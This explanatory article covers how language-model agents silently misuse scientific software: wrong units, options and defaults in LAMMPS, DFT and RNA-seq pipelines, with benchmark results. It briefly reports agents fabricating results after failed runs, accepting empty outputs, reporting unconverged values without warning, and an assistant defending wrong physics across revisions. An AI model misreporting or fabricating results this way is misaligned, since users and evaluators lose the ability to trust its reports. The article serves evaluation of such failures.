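# Silent misuse of scientific software by language-model agents

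## What silent misuse is and why a finished run proves little

Much of modern chemistry, biology and materials science depends on specialised programs, such as those that calculate how atoms move, compare DNA sequences or search protein databases. Users have to choose the settings, start the run and interpret the results. Language-model agents now do part of this work. An agent is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, reads the output and decides on the next step until it submits an answer. Agents, like people, make mistakes with scientific software, and often the mistake stops the run. Silent misuse happens when an agent passes a setting that the program accepts but that makes no sense for the problem, the program finishes normally, and the agent reports a believable number that is wrong. Anyone who evaluates agents has to worry about this, because a hurried grader looks for a finished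 run and a believable number.

### One job from request to answer

Suppose a battery researcher wants to know how fast lithium ions spread through a liquid electrolyte, the fluid between a battery's electrodes. Park, Chung and colleagues (2026) tested Paimon, a system of several cooperating agents, on this task in *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations*, and it will be the running example here. The request, a few lines of plain English, is to run a quick simulation of a lithium salt in a given solvent, at room temperature and ordinary pressure, and report the diffusion coefficient, which measures how fast the ions spread.

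The agent uses molecular dynamics for this. LAMMPS, a widely used molecular dynamics program, starts from about a thousand atoms in a box, computes the force on each one, moves them all a tiny distance, and repeats. Each repetition covers one time step, usually one or two femtoseconds (fs). A femtosecond is a millionth of a nanosecond, so simulating a nanosecond at 1 fs per step takes a million steps.

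To start the simulation, the agent writes an input script, a text file that sets the temperature, the time step, the length of the run and the quantities to record. A wrapper, the code that lets the agent call LAMMPS as a tool, takes the script, starts the job and returns what the program printed. LAMMPS writes a trajectory (the positions of the atoms over time) and a log, which records temperature, pressure and energy during the run, along with error messages and some warnings. Warnings that arise during a run are printed to the screen but not to the log file, so an agent that reads only the log will miss them.

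From the trajectory a second program works out the mean-squared displacement: how far each lithium ion has moved from its starting point, squared, and averaged over the ions. In a liquid this average settles into growing in proportion to time, and the diffusion coefficient D follows from the slope:

mean-squared displacement ≈ 6 × D × time

The agent fits a straight line, divides the slope by six, and writes the user a sentence with one number in it.

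The harness is the software around all of this that gives the model its tools, instructions, memory and limits. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. The transcript is the full record of messages, tool calls and tool outputs in one run. A mistake can enter at any step between the request and the final sentence, and it may not show at the next step.

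### What counts as silent misuse

An agent silently misuses scientific software when its run appears to have succeeded, the result is invalid for the user's purpose, nothing in the answer warns the user, and the cause lies in how the agent used the software. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) uses a similar definition, without the last condition, to audit a collection of biology tools. The definition includes the user's purpose because validity depends on it. A rough diffusion coefficient may be good enough to rank two solvents that differ tenfold but useless for a comparison with a careful experiment.

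Crashes and results so absurd that any user would reject them are loud errors, which don't meet the first condition. Benign errors, where the agent departs from its instructions but the result is still valid, don't meet the second.

A model can misuse software even if it answers chemistry questions correctly. At one stage of the electrolyte job, the agent has to find the moment when the simulated liquid came closest to its average density. In some of Park and colleagues' runs, it read the LAMMPS log under a wrong assumption and picked the wrong moment. It could make this mistake without getting any fact about liquids wrong. Factual errors are a separate problem, which a quiz can catch. If a model gives the wrong diffusion coefficient for lithium from memory, for example, it has used no software.

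Silent misuse is harder to separate from deception, because the same run can lead to either. *PRBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents reproduce physics papers from start to finish, includes a task in computational electrodynamics where OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote scripts that ran without an error but produced no output. After failures like this, the agents typically accepted the output as valid, and in the worst cases they made results up. Accepting the empty run is misuse, while making up a result is deception, because the reported number never came from the software. The definition of silent misuse applies whether or not the model noticed that something was wrong, which is often hard to establish from a transcript. Paimon's review step makes a similar distinction. A panel of language models checks each piece of work and returns ordinary mistakes to the agent for revision, but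 the work fails outright if even one panel member votes that the agent knew it had failed and fabricated results to pass the checks.

The third condition, that nobody warns the user, is not always clear-cut. Park and colleagues ran the whole electrolyte job 30 times. They instructed the agent to extend the simulation by another nanosecond if the straight line fitted the mean-squared displacement too poorly (an R² below 0.97, where 1 is a perfect fit). The fit fell just short in seven runs. In three of these, the agent extended the simulation as instructed. In another three, it reported the unconverged value but said the fit was inadequate and recommended a longer run. In the remaining run, it reported the unconverged value without a warning. Park and colleagues count the three answers with warnings as benign and the one without as silent.

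"Benign" is a slightly odd word for the annotated answers, because the note helps the user address the problem but doesn't make the diffusion coefficient any better converged. Under the definition above, these three runs are not silent misuse, but only because the note was specific about both the defect and the remedy. A general remark that longer simulations might improve accuracy would be true of nearly every simulation, and would not tell the user that this one had missed its own criterion. If the next program in the pipeline (or an automatic grader) extracts the number and discards the note, the weakness becomes silent again for everyone downstream.

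### Why a moderate mistake can be the hardest to see

The error from a single wrong setting can be benign, silent or loud, depending on the value chosen. In Park and colleagues' example, the instructions call for a time step of 2 fs. If an agent sets 1 fs instead, the error is benign because the simulation only needs twice as many steps to cover the same time. At 3 fs the error is silent because the run still finishes but the thermodynamics are corrupt. At 10 fs the error is loud because the simulation crashes at once.

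The time step must be short compared with the fastest motion in the liquid, which is the vibration of bonds to hydrogen, the lightest atom. A step that is slightly too long tracks this motion inaccurately, and a much longer one moves atoms so far that the forces become enormous. The safe value therefore depends on the job and can change within it. In the electrolyte workflow, the agent first gives the hydrogen atoms the mass of tritium, a heavier isotope, and runs with 2 fs steps to save time. It then restores the true mass and drops to 1 fs. If it restored the mass but forgot to shorten the step, it would be using a value that was correct earlier in the same job.

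A more harmful error is not necessarily more likely to be noticed. People tend to notice and fix gross mistakes, while moderate ones pass into the results. *Can We Trust LLMs for Complex Earth System Model Analysis?*, by Zhou, Qian and Leung, describes two runs of the same task, a water balance for six river basins. In one, the script gave five of the six basins identical values, so that the Amazon had the same rainfall as the Orange River in southern Africa. Any hydrologist would reject that figure on sight. In the other, the script didn't account for coastal grid cells being partly ocean, which pulled the basin averages towards zero. The averages were still within 1–2% of the reference, and the figure was polished and had the right layout. Whether a 1–2% error makes the result invalid depends on what someone wants it for, though Zhou and colleagues count a run as a success only if its output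 matches the reference files bit for bit. But the error is systematic, and nobody would have found it by looking at the figure.

Large errors can also go unnoticed. Chiang and He (2026), in *False Summit and Silent Drift*, describe a researcher with no training in fluid mechanics who used GPT and Claude to help build a model of graphene growing on copper foil in a hot gas. At one point the gas entered the simulated furnace at 14.6 metres per second, about four times the correct value of 3.45. The correct value follows from the flow rates, the operating conditions and the width of the tube, yet the error survived thirteen further prompts. Chiang and He call this silent drift. They use another term, false summit, for a simulation that converges and looks plausible but has the wrong physics in it. The researcher's model showed methane falling to about 27% of its inlet level, as if the growing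 graphene had consumed it. The real cause was an equation suited to a gas of constant density, when the density in the furnace varied about fourfold. This is a case study of one researcher, but it suggests that whether an error is noticed depends on what the reader expects, since someone with no expectation about methane has no reason to find the result surprising.

Asking the assistant was not much of a safeguard either. The simulated graphene covered the surface about 200 times too fast, yet the assistant defended a series of wrong results across three revisions of the model. It gave plausible-sounding physical arguments based on the ratio of reaction speed to transport speed.

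### Why ordinary software tests miss it

Tests are the standard defence for most code, and Anthropic describes coding agents as a natural fit for automatic grading, which checks whether the code runs and the tests pass. In the electrolyte job there may be no faulty code to find, because LAMMPS ran the script as written. According to the LAMMPS manual page *Common issues that are often regarded as bugs*, the program has checks for errors, but it cannot detect mistakes of physics such as too big a time step, and it "does not know what you intend to do". Even arguments in the wrong order may go undetected if the command can accept the misplaced value.

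A script can be syntactically valid and still be wrong, as Park and colleagues found when they tested the LAMMPS-writing agent alone. They asked for the mean-squared displacement of the lithium ions and collected 100 scripts from the plainest version of the agent, which used OpenAI's small model GPT-5-mini and could search the manual. All 100 scripts were syntactically correct, but only one was right. The other 99 switched on an option that subtracts the average drift of the lithium ions alone, apparently because the instructions had asked for something that sounds similar, removing the drift of the whole system. Adding a model that marked the relevant passages of the manual raised the pass rate to 66%, so the failure was not a fixed limit of the agent, but a syntax check would not have detected any difference between the two versions because all their scripts would have passed.

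Stricter input checks alone do not ensure that a simulation matches the user's request. Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi (2026), in *Reliability by Architecture*, built a harness around GEOS, a simulator of underground flow and rock mechanics. They distinguish between an input file that has a permitted structure and one that matches the request. A plausible permeability (how easily fluid passes through rock) in the wrong layer is within every permitted range, so only a comparison with the request exposes the error. In their trials, giving the model documentation and examples raised the number of structurally valid inputs from 5 of 20 to 20 of 20, but all 20 simulations were acceptable only when fixed code also prepared the input. One repair cleared some warnings by deleting the event that drove the calculation, and the simulator then exited without taking any time steps.

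Checking the end state instead of the agent's word helps less here than it does elsewhere. In Anthropic's example, an agent says it has booked a flight, and the evaluator can check the database for the reservation. The electrolyte job leaves a file with a diffusion coefficient in it, but the file is there whether the number is right or wrong. Of Park and colleagues' 30 complete runs with Paimon, none failed visibly and four were silently wrong. When they gave the same job to a single GPT-5 agent that held all the tools and instructions itself, one run in 30 failed visibly and 12 of the other 29 were silently wrong. These rates will not apply to other systems, because they come from one workflow and a 2025 model, and Park and colleagues did not try to optimize the single agent.

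The remaining difficulty is that the right answer is often unknown. The rules for the forces in a simulated liquid fix its density, but apart from trivial cases, the only way to learn that density is to run a simulation. Schappals, Mecklenfeld and colleagues (2017) point out in *Round Robin Study* that a model's true value is out of reach and that one only ever has a simulation result.

### Trained scientists do it too

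Schappals and colleagues tested how far apart such results can be when experts produce them. Five research groups used eight molecular simulation programs on the same 24 tasks, which involved calculating the density and energy of four simple liquids, such as propane and butane, with the force rules specified in advance. The groups worked separately and sent their numbers to a coordinator, who replied only with a hint about which results were far from the others. Some of the first results differed enormously, mostly because of input errors and misunderstandings. The groups would probably have caught some of these mistakes on their own by checking for internal consistency, but Schappals and colleagues judged that others would have stayed hidden without the comparison.

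After about six months of corrections, the gross errors were mostly gone, but the groups still disagreed. For butane with rigid bonds, the densities were within 0.4% of their mean, which is close enough for many uses but often outside the statistical error bars of the individual runs. For ethane with bonds that could stretch, the spread reached 4.9%. These error bars measure the random scatter within one simulation and don't show whether a setting is wrong. Park and colleagues see a similar pattern in their agent's varied handling of the poor fit, but the variation among agent runs comes from gaps in the instructions, which a developer can fill.

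A larger example comes from biology, where Microsoft Excel turns certain gene names into dates when someone opens or pastes a list, so that *MARCH1* becomes the first of March. This is a default, which is what a program does unless the user tells it otherwise, and Excel gives no notice of the change. The 2016 survey *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* found corrupted names in 704 of 3,597 papers with gene lists in Excel files, or 19.6%. Although that finding drew a good deal of attention, *Gene name errors* (Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues, 2021) found errors in 3,436 of 11,117 papers from 2014 to 2020, or 30.9%, with no substantial decline after 2016. The second survey covered many more journals, and its software also recognised names that Excel had turned into five-digit numbers, its internal code for dates, so the higher figure does not mean that biologists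 had become more careless.

Authors, reviewers and editors let these errors through in nearly a third of the papers, sometimes in lists of tens of thousands of genes. Some have argued that the errors rarely affect a paper's conclusions, and many may well be benign in the sense used here. The committee that names human genes eventually stopped waiting for users to change their habits. *The importance of being the HGNC* recounts that the committee renamed 27 genes, including *MARCH1*, which is now *MARCHF1*, so that Excel would not alter them.

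## Wrong units, parameters and defaults in chemistry and materials simulation

Simulation programs take most of their settings as numbers without units and short keywords. Someone who types 2000 into a LAMMPS script may mean metres per second, but the program reads the number in the unit system the script declares. A keyword can also do something other than its name suggests, and a default can be wrong for the material being simulated.

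### Numbers without units

One of the unit systems in LAMMPS, "metal", measures length in ångströms (Å), time in picoseconds (ps) and energy in electronvolts. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre and a picosecond is a thousand femtoseconds, so

1 m/s = 10¹⁰ Å ÷ 10¹² ps = 0.01 Å/ps

and 2000 m/s is 20 Å/ps. An agent that enters 2000 has asked for 200 kilometres per second. The speed is 100 times too high, and because kinetic energy grows with the square of the speed, the energy is 10,000 times too high. For a niobium atom it goes from about 2 electronvolts to about 19,000.

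The script is well formed, so LAMMPS will start the run. Suppose it fires a small niobium projectile across a 1.5-nanometre gap into a niobium target, with a time step of 1 fs. The projectile moves 2 Å per step and crosses the gap within eight steps instead of 750. After the impact, the program will probably lose track of atoms and stop. The error also shows in the log, though less clearly than one might expect, because the standard temperature in LAMMPS counts the projectile's flight as heat. Even the correct script therefore starts at several thousand kelvin, while the wrong one starts in the tens of millions.

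Energy units are more treacherous. Chemists quote reaction barriers, the energy that molecules need in order to react, in both kilojoules and kilocalories per mole, and a kilocalorie is 4.184 kilojoules. Suppose a program computes a barrier of 20 kJ/mol and the agent reports it as 20 kcal/mol, which is 83.7 kJ/mol. The rate of the reaction depends on the barrier exponentially:

rate ∝ exp(−barrier / RT)

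The mislabelled barrier is 63.7 kJ/mol too high. At room temperature, RT is 2.48 kJ/mol, so the error is 25.7 times RT and slows the calculated reaction by a factor of e^25.7, or about 10¹¹. By the standard rate formula, molecules that should react in under a nanosecond are predicted to take about a minute.

Both numbers are ordinary barriers, so a chemist would not question either. The calculation was fine, and rerunning it would return the same 20. The unit printed in the program's output would reveal the error, as would any observation of the reaction's actual rate. A fourfold error in an energy can therefore do far more damage than a hundredfold error in a speed, because the wrong speed breaks the simulation while the wrong energy looks normal. Unit errors in agents' final answers can also be obvious. The one visible failure among Park and colleagues' single-agent electrolyte runs was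 an impossible diffusion coefficient caused by a bad conversion.

### What 240 scripts looked like

Holbrook, Verduzco and Strachan (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages*, measured how often models get such settings right. They gave eight models plain-language descriptions of three simulations and collected ten LAMMPS scripts from each model for each description. The easiest task was to let an aluminium crystal settle at room temperature and pressure. The next was to heat a nickel crystal steadily from 300 to 2500 K, past its melting point. The hardest was the niobium impact at 2 kilometres per second. The models wrote each script in a single attempt, without tools, so they were not working as agents.

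A parser then checked each script's grammar, and LAMMPS ran it for ten steps. If that run failed, Holbrook and colleagues switched off the forces between atoms and tried again, to see whether the choice of force model was the only problem. Scripts that ran were then checked against a list of physical settings such as lattice spacing, temperature, time step and heating rate.

| Task | Scripts | Passed the parser | Ran ten steps unaided | Correct as written |
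|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium at rest | 80 | 76 | 61 | 58 |
| Nickel, heated | 80 | 69 | 26 | 23 |
| Niobium impact | 80 | 48 | 11 | 1 |

Most of the wrong scripts failed visibly. Of the 98 scripts that ran unaided, 82 were correct and 16 were wrong, ten of them on the impact task. Some of the 16 might have crashed later, since the test was only ten steps long.

Loud failures are more worrying than they look, because an agent would not stop at the first crash. The most common error was in the line that selects the force model. Metals often use the embedded atom model, which has several closely related variants in LAMMPS, and the scripts tended to name the plain "eam" where the task called for "eam/alloy". LAMMPS often rejected such scripts at once. Holbrook and colleagues found that of 29 nickel scripts with a fault in this line, only about half would have been correct without it. The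 others also had errors such as a wrong heating rate, so an agent that fixed the crash and went on would have run the wrong simulation.

Several of the remaining errors were numbers that the model should have worked out. In the impact task, scripts frequently gave the projectile's speed as 2000, without converting the units. Many scripts set the crystal's lattice constant, the spacing of its repeating unit, to a placeholder of 1 Å. The real value for niobium is 3.3 Å, so the crystal would be about 36 times too dense. The first pressure in the log would be enormous, and a picture of the atoms would immediately show the problem.

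A related unit error is much harder to notice. LAMMPS measures the regions of a simulation box in lattice spacings unless the script specifies box units, which here are ångströms. In niobium, a 1.5 nm gap entered as 15 therefore becomes nearly 50 Å wide instead of 15 Å. The projectile still flies at the right speed and hits the target less than 2 ps late, and nothing in the log looks odd. Holbrook and colleagues include mixed-up box and lattice units among the typical failures they illustrate for this task, along with wrong gaps and, in one case, a missing target.

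Newer models write scripts that are more likely to parse, run and be judged correct. The study's five older models, from 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5), wrote scripts of which 74% passed the parser, 32% ran on the first attempt and 27% were correct. For three models from March and April 2026 (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7), the figures were 91%, 55% and 46%. Domain experts checked the older models' scripts by hand, but the 46% comes from an automatic version of the checklist that nobody has yet verified.

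On the impact task, only two of the older models' 50 scripts ran unaided, and one of them, by GPT-5, was fully correct. Nine of the newer models' 30 scripts ran, but none was correct. The numbers are small, and the automatic checklist may have rejected a valid script. Still, this is roughly the pattern to expect if models learn LAMMPS syntax faster than the physics, with fewer scripts crashing and more simulating the wrong system.

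Holbrook and colleagues then packaged their automatic checks as a tool that an agent could call while writing a script. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 each tried the three tasks once, and five of the six scripts were correct, including Opus 4.7's script for the impact. It is unclear how much the checks contributed. The first drafts passed with few errors, so the agents repaired little, and the tool came with a guide to common mistakes that may have helped more than the checks did.

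The sixth script, by Sonnet 4.6, multiplied its dimensions by the lattice spacing one extra time, which made the system 3.3 times too large in each direction. The script passed every automatic check. According to Holbrook and colleagues, only a person who looked at the thermodynamic output or a picture of the system would have found the error.

For the aluminium crystal at 300 K, Opus 4.7 correctly started the atoms with velocities for 600 K. Atoms that start exactly on their lattice sites soon lose about half of their kinetic energy to stretching bonds, so the temperature settles near 300 K. A checker that compared the two temperatures without accounting for this would reject a valid script.

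Other systems with built-in checks have had similar results. *ChatAtom* (2026) describes a group of agents that write and review LAMMPS scripts. Across eight tasks and six models, more of its scripts ran to completion and more of the resulting values were physically correct than when the same models answered directly. *LatticeMind* (2026) applies fixed checks to quantum-mechanical calculations on materials, stopping badly formed inputs, missing files and mismatches between stages before the compute-intensive calculation begins. Checking whether the result is physically valid still requires convergence tests (repeating the calculation with finer settings until the result stops changing), a judgement about the model and an expert's review.

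### Options that change the quantity

An option can also change what the program measures without changing the simulation. In Park and colleagues' lithium task, all 99 wrong scripts used the "com" (centre of mass) option, which subtracts the ions' own average drift.

The effect on the result is easy to work out. If ion i has moved by Δᵢ, and Δ̄ is the average movement of all N ions, then

average of |Δᵢ − Δ̄|² = average of |Δᵢ|² − |Δ̄|²

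The script computes the left side, but the user wanted the first term on the right. When the ions move independently, |Δ̄|² averages 1/N of the true mean-squared displacement, so the diffusion coefficient comes out too low by a fraction 1/N. For ten lithium ions, about as many as a box of a thousand atoms might hold, the error is 10%. If the ions tend to move together, the error is larger.

This result doesn't look wrong, because the subtracted part also grows in proportion to time, so the plot is still a straight line and would pass a test of the fit. The trajectory itself is sound, and repeating the analysis on it with the option switched off would expose the difference in seconds, but somebody would first have to suspect the option.

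The second task was to record what LAMMPS needs for the thermal conductivity of a material by the Green–Kubo method, which works from the small spontaneous fluctuations of the heat flux in a system at equilibrium. LAMMPS assembles the flux J from each atom's energy eᵢ, velocity vᵢ and stress Sᵢ, in a volume V:

J = (1/V) × [ Σ eᵢvᵢ − Σ Sᵢvᵢ ]

The first sum is the energy that atoms carry as they move. The second is the energy that they pass to their neighbours by pushing on them, so its stress term should include only the contribution from forces. By default, the stress command in LAMMPS also includes a contribution from the atoms' own motion, which the keyword "virial" leaves out.

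A script without the keyword adds an extra term, mᵢvᵢ²vᵢ, for every atom of mass mᵢ. That is twice the kinetic energy already in the first sum, so the flux counts kinetic energy three times. The run still finishes, and the fluctuations look normal. The extra term matters more in a liquid than in a solid, where atoms only vibrate in place and much of it may average out. Park and colleagues' human graders classed the omission as a silent error.

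Each version of the agent again wrote 100 scripts. The helper that marks passages in the manual raised the pass rate on the heat-flux task from 42% to 72%. Adding the review panel, which here sees the script before the job is submitted, raised it to 95%. The panel caught the missing keyword by comparing the script with the manual page on heat flux, and gave the omission as its reason for returning the script. The helper and the panel ran on GPT-5, a larger model than the one that wrote the scripts.

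The third task was harder. It simulates copper atoms landing on a slab of amorphous tantalum nitride, which requires dividing the slab into layers and treating each one differently. No script from the plain agent passed. The marked passages raised the pass rate to 19%, and the review panel raised it to 34%. When the newer GPT-5.4 replaced every model, 64% of 50 scripts passed. The main obstacle was a rule about where new atoms may appear. The rule is on the manual page for the "deposit" command, but an agent defining the region would look at the page for "region". The helper that marks passages reads only one page at a time. The stronger model was better at handling information spread over two pages.

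Breaking this rule makes LAMMPS fail during the run, so the deposition errors were mostly loud. Human experts graded five scripts from each version of the agent. All five of the plain agent's lithium scripts had silent errors. Of the five deposition scripts written with GPT-5.4, two had loud errors and none had silent ones. Five scripts is a small sample, but the contrast suggests that a task's difficulty is a poor predictor of how dangerous its errors are. The lithium script is short and routine, and its usual error would have reached the user. Park and colleagues tried GPT-5.4 only on the deposition task, so their trials don't show whether a newer model would avoid the "com" or "virial" mistake without help.

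### Defaults and methods that do not fit the material

When an agent wrongly relies on a default, every line of its script may be correct, because the error is a missing line. *CompMat-Bench* (Zhang, Felix and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from density functional theory (DFT), the standard quantum-mechanical method for computing the energy of a material. The usual approximations in DFT describe chemical bonds well but largely miss van der Waals attraction, a weak force between atoms that share no bond. This is often tolerable for a block of metal, but in a bilayer, which consists of two sheets of material each a few atoms thick, van der Waals attraction provides most of the force that holds the sheets together.

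A correction is available, but the user has to switch it on. Without it, the program still finds a lowest-energy arrangement of atoms and reports normal convergence, but the sheets may sit too far apart and bind too weakly. If they do, anything that depends on their spacing is also wrong. A user could catch the problem by comparing the spacing with a measured value or by noticing a binding energy suspiciously close to zero. Zhang and colleagues examined the failures of four agents, and all four left the correction out. One ran on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one on Gemini 3.8 Flash, and two on GPT-5.6 Sol in different harnesses.

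Another of their tasks shows how much the evaluation affects whether an error is silent. The agents had to prepare LAMMPS inputs for a bilayer of tungsten disulfide and tungsten diselenide with six atom types. The line that sets the forces between the sheets must name an element for each of the six types. The manual doesn't state this rule, and its example has two atom types and two names. The agents copied the example and gave only two names. In repeated runs, three models made the same mistake in all 15 trials.

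The task required only the input files, and nobody ran LAMMPS on them, so no error message appeared. All 18 software usage errors that Zhang and colleagues counted in three models came from tasks of this kind. In longer jobs where the agents ran the programs themselves, they could correct an input that failed. The six-name mistake is therefore a weak example of silent misuse in practice, but it does show that models from different companies can make the same mistake. If a user had asked a second model to prepare the same file and the two had agreed, that would not have been evidence that the file was correct.

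Better models have closed most of these gaps, but not all. In the repeated runs, GPT-5.6 Sol failed only seven times in 100, and five of those failures were on this one task. The full comparison covered nine models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon. The best of the nine passed 92 of 94 tasks when the prompt explained the method, so it can have made this kind of mistake on at most two tasks.

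One setting that can be silently wrong in calculations on single molecules is the spin multiplicity, which is the number of unpaired electrons plus one. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Crucible*, point out that a DFT calculation with the wrong multiplicity can still converge and return a plausible energy. The program can reject only impossible combinations, such as one unpaired electron in a molecule with an even number of electrons. The oxygen molecule has 16 electrons, and in its most stable state two are unpaired, so its multiplicity is 3. A user who assumes that all its electrons are paired, as they are in most stable molecules, will enter 1. The program then calculates a real state, the lowest one with all electrons paired, but its energy is about 23 kcal/mol higher. The user can catch the error by running the calculation with both multiplicities and keeping the result with the lower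 energy.

Liu and colleagues also describe a case where the method could not represent the molecule. An agent running on NVIDIA's Nemotron-3.5-Lightning had to calculate the barrier of an SN2 reaction, in which a negative ion attacks a carbon atom and pushes another group off. It chose CCSD(T), a method that chemists regard as very accurate. Such calculations build electron clouds from a fixed set of mathematical functions, called the basis set. The agent chose a basis set without diffuse functions, which reach far from the nucleus and are needed because the extra electron of a negative ion is loosely held and spreads far out. All six calculations finished, and the agent reported a barrier of −14.0 kcal/mol.

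The missing functions make the calculated barrier too low. The barrier is the energy at the top of the path minus the energy of the separate reactants, and leaving out the functions raises the reactant energy more. In a small free ion, the extra electron is squeezed into too little space, so the calculated energy is much too high. At the top of the path, the charge spreads over a larger molecule, whose other functions help to describe it.

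In gas-phase SN2 reactions, the attraction between the ion and the molecule can bring the top of the path below the energy of the separate reactants. A negative barrier, which would be impossible in many other reactions, therefore doesn't show that the calculation is wrong. Repeating the calculation with diffuse functions would reveal the error, because the barrier would shift by far more than the 2 kcal/mol that Liu and colleagues allow.

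The 14 models tested included GLM-5.3, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and two of OpenAI's open models, but none of the closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. All 14 made errors on energies, barriers and properties in solution, even in runs where every calculation finished within the computing budget. The barrier scores do not follow the overall ranking. Two of Google's Gemma-4 models got 83% of barriers right, against 77% for GLM-5.3, the overall leader, and 57% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning. In simulation as a whole, about 78% of failures were values outside the tolerance, and for most models, more of these values were within twice the tolerance than beyond it. Errors of that size are hard to spot without the reference answer.

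### Which errors molecular dynamics benchmarks record

Failure counts from larger benchmarks suggest how common the silent cases are, but they need careful reading. *MDGYM* (Kumar, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 169 simulation problems in LAMMPS and in GROMACS, a program used mainly for proteins and other biological molecules. The agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, and the open-source OpenHands with two open models, all run in April and May 2026. Claude Code and Codex each solved 21% of the easy problems and 4% of the hard ones.

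Kumar and colleagues argue that a simulation with the wrong force model or time step will usually run to the end without an error message, though the errors they classified were mostly not silent. In LAMMPS, about three quarters were syntax errors. A wrongly specified force model accounted for 17.6% of errors, and atoms lost from the simulation for 13.6%. In GROMACS, the most common error, at 29.0%, was a mismatch between the coordinates and the topology, the file that lists the atoms with their bonds and force parameters. These figures don't refute the argument, because a wrong setting that produces no error message is hard to catch in such a classification.

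Counting only the answers that agents delivered shows the silent cases more clearly. On easy problems, Claude Code produced an answer in 33% of runs and a correct one in 21%, so more than a third of its answers were wrong. On hard problems, it produced an answer in 25% of runs and a correct one in 4%, so roughly five of every six answers were wrong. The figures for Codex are almost the same. A user who saw only the delivered answers would have had little reason to expect so many to be wrong.

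The score may understate the quality of some of these answers. Kumar and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it was within 5% of the reference, and they failed any run in which the agent had guessed. When five human experts worked through a sample of the problems, 8 of their 95 values fell outside the 5% range, but that error rate is far too low to explain five wrong answers in six.

Part of the gap comes from settings chosen after the simulation is over. Kumar and colleagues give the example of the glass transition temperature, at which a cooling liquid stiffens into a glass. The usual method plots density against temperature, fits one straight line to the hot end and another to the cold end, and takes the point where they cross. Whoever runs the analysis chooses which temperatures to include in each fit, and different choices give noticeably different answers from the same sound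 simulation. Shifting the boundaries slightly and checking how much the answer changes would show how far to trust it.

Newer open models do better on related tasks. MDArena, another 2026 benchmark, takes its tasks from real biomolecular research projects and, according to *ElectrolyteMD-Bench* (2026), emphasises preparing the system and analysing the output. Liu and colleagues found that only 33 of its 50 tasks had a reference solution that earned full marks in their environment, and they included 20 of the 50 in their own tests. GPT-oss-20b, which had not fully solved any problem in Kumar and colleagues' tests, earned 16% of the available credit, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro earned 65%.

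## Wrong settings and incomplete data in bioinformatics

Many bioinformatics pipelines end in a list of genes, which looks much the same whatever went wrong along the way. This makes errors harder to notice than in a simulation of a liquid, where a chemist who knows the liquid will spot a wrong density. RNA sequencing, for example, measures how active each gene is. A machine reads millions of short fragments copied from a sample's RNA. One program finds where each fragment, or read, belongs in the genome, another counts the reads that land on each gene, and a third compares the counts between, say, tumours and healthy tissue. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, and nobody knows how active each should be in a given experiment. A list of 300 that differ will nearly always include a few that fit the hypothesis, even if the pipeline was faulty.

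Each program in a bioinformatics pipeline passes its output to the next as a file, and files that look alike can follow different conventions for genome version, position numbering or read direction. Fa, Čuljak and colleagues (2026) found in *BioAgent Bench* that frontier agents can run such pipelines to the end without elaborate harnesses, so these files may now pass between programs without a person opening them.

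Longer pipelines also leave more room for an early error to spread. In *OmicsBench*, Shaked and Nagisetty (2026) gave 12 models 97 analyses built from published studies, each split into subtasks. Every model scored lower on subtasks that built on its own earlier answers. In *BixBench3*, Koch, Wassie and colleagues (2026) had 13 models rebuild 138 data files from 20 published studies, and the success rate did not fall steadily with each step. On average, the models reproduced 30% of the files that come directly from raw data, 44% of those one step further on and 24% of the rest. Later steps may simply be harder, so these figures don't prove that early errors spread.

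Sometimes a single wrong setting causes the error. *Benchmarking LLM-based agents for single-cell omics analysis* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested models from early 2025 and often traced poor agreement with the reference results to wrong parameters, such as the mode of scVelo. This program estimates whether each gene in a cell is becoming more or less active. It accepts several modes, and all of them can give a normal-looking answer.

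### Counting reads on the wrong strand

Genes lie on both strands of the DNA. Some laboratory protocols preserve which strand a piece of RNA came from, and others do not. Of those that do, some produce reads that match the gene's own strand and others the opposite strand. Whoever counts the reads has to tell the program which of these three kinds the data is.

Two common counting programs, featureCounts and htseq-count, offer the same three strand settings but have different defaults. By default, featureCounts ignores the strand, while htseq-count uses "yes", which counts only reads on the gene's own strand. According to the HTSeq manual, this default loses half of the reads if the data carry no strand information.

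The table shows the read count each default gives for a gene that should have 1,000 reads. The counts are invented, on the assumption that 2% of the reads in a stranded library end up on the wrong strand and that no other gene overlaps this one.

| Library | featureCounts default | htseq-count default |
|---|---|---|
| No strand information | 1,000 | 500 |
| Reads match the gene's strand | 1,000 | 980 |
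| Reads match the opposite strand | 1,000 | 20 |

The drop to 500 is hard to notice because every gene loses about half of its reads. If a gene is twice as active in tumours, 1,000 reads versus 2,000 becomes 500 versus 1,000, which is still a twofold difference. A grader that compared only these ratios would pass the run. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro*, which presents a genomics benchmark, warns that if a problem is too insensitive numerically, an agent can make fundamental errors and still pass.

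Losing reads makes the counts less precise. The random scatter in a count of n reads is roughly √n, or 1/√n relative to the count, so halving n increases the relative scatter by about 41%. Weakly active genes that would have barely passed a significance test now fail it. The user gets a somewhat shorter list of genes and cannot tell which ones are missing.

A drop to 20 should be obvious to anyone who looks at the count table. htseq-count also reports how many reads it could not assign to any gene, and here that would be nearly all of them. But the next step in most pipelines rescales the counts, for example to reads per million, so that samples of different sizes can be compared. If a sample has 20 million reads and only 2% are assigned to genes, those 400,000 reads are enough for the analysis to continue, and rescaling returns the counts to their usual range.

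The wrong strand setting adds noise to the rescaled table and can also make an inactive gene appear among the most active in the sample, because reads from a highly active gene count towards any gene that overlaps it on the opposite strand. An agent that goes straight from counting to comparison can hide an error that was obvious in the counts.

The featureCounts default is safer here, but it loses some reads. When two genes overlap on opposite strands, a program that ignores the strand can't tell which gene a read in the overlap came from, and featureCounts normally discards such reads. This lowers the counts only for genes with such overlaps. An agent that swaps one program for the other and keeps the default options may therefore get quite different tables from the same data.

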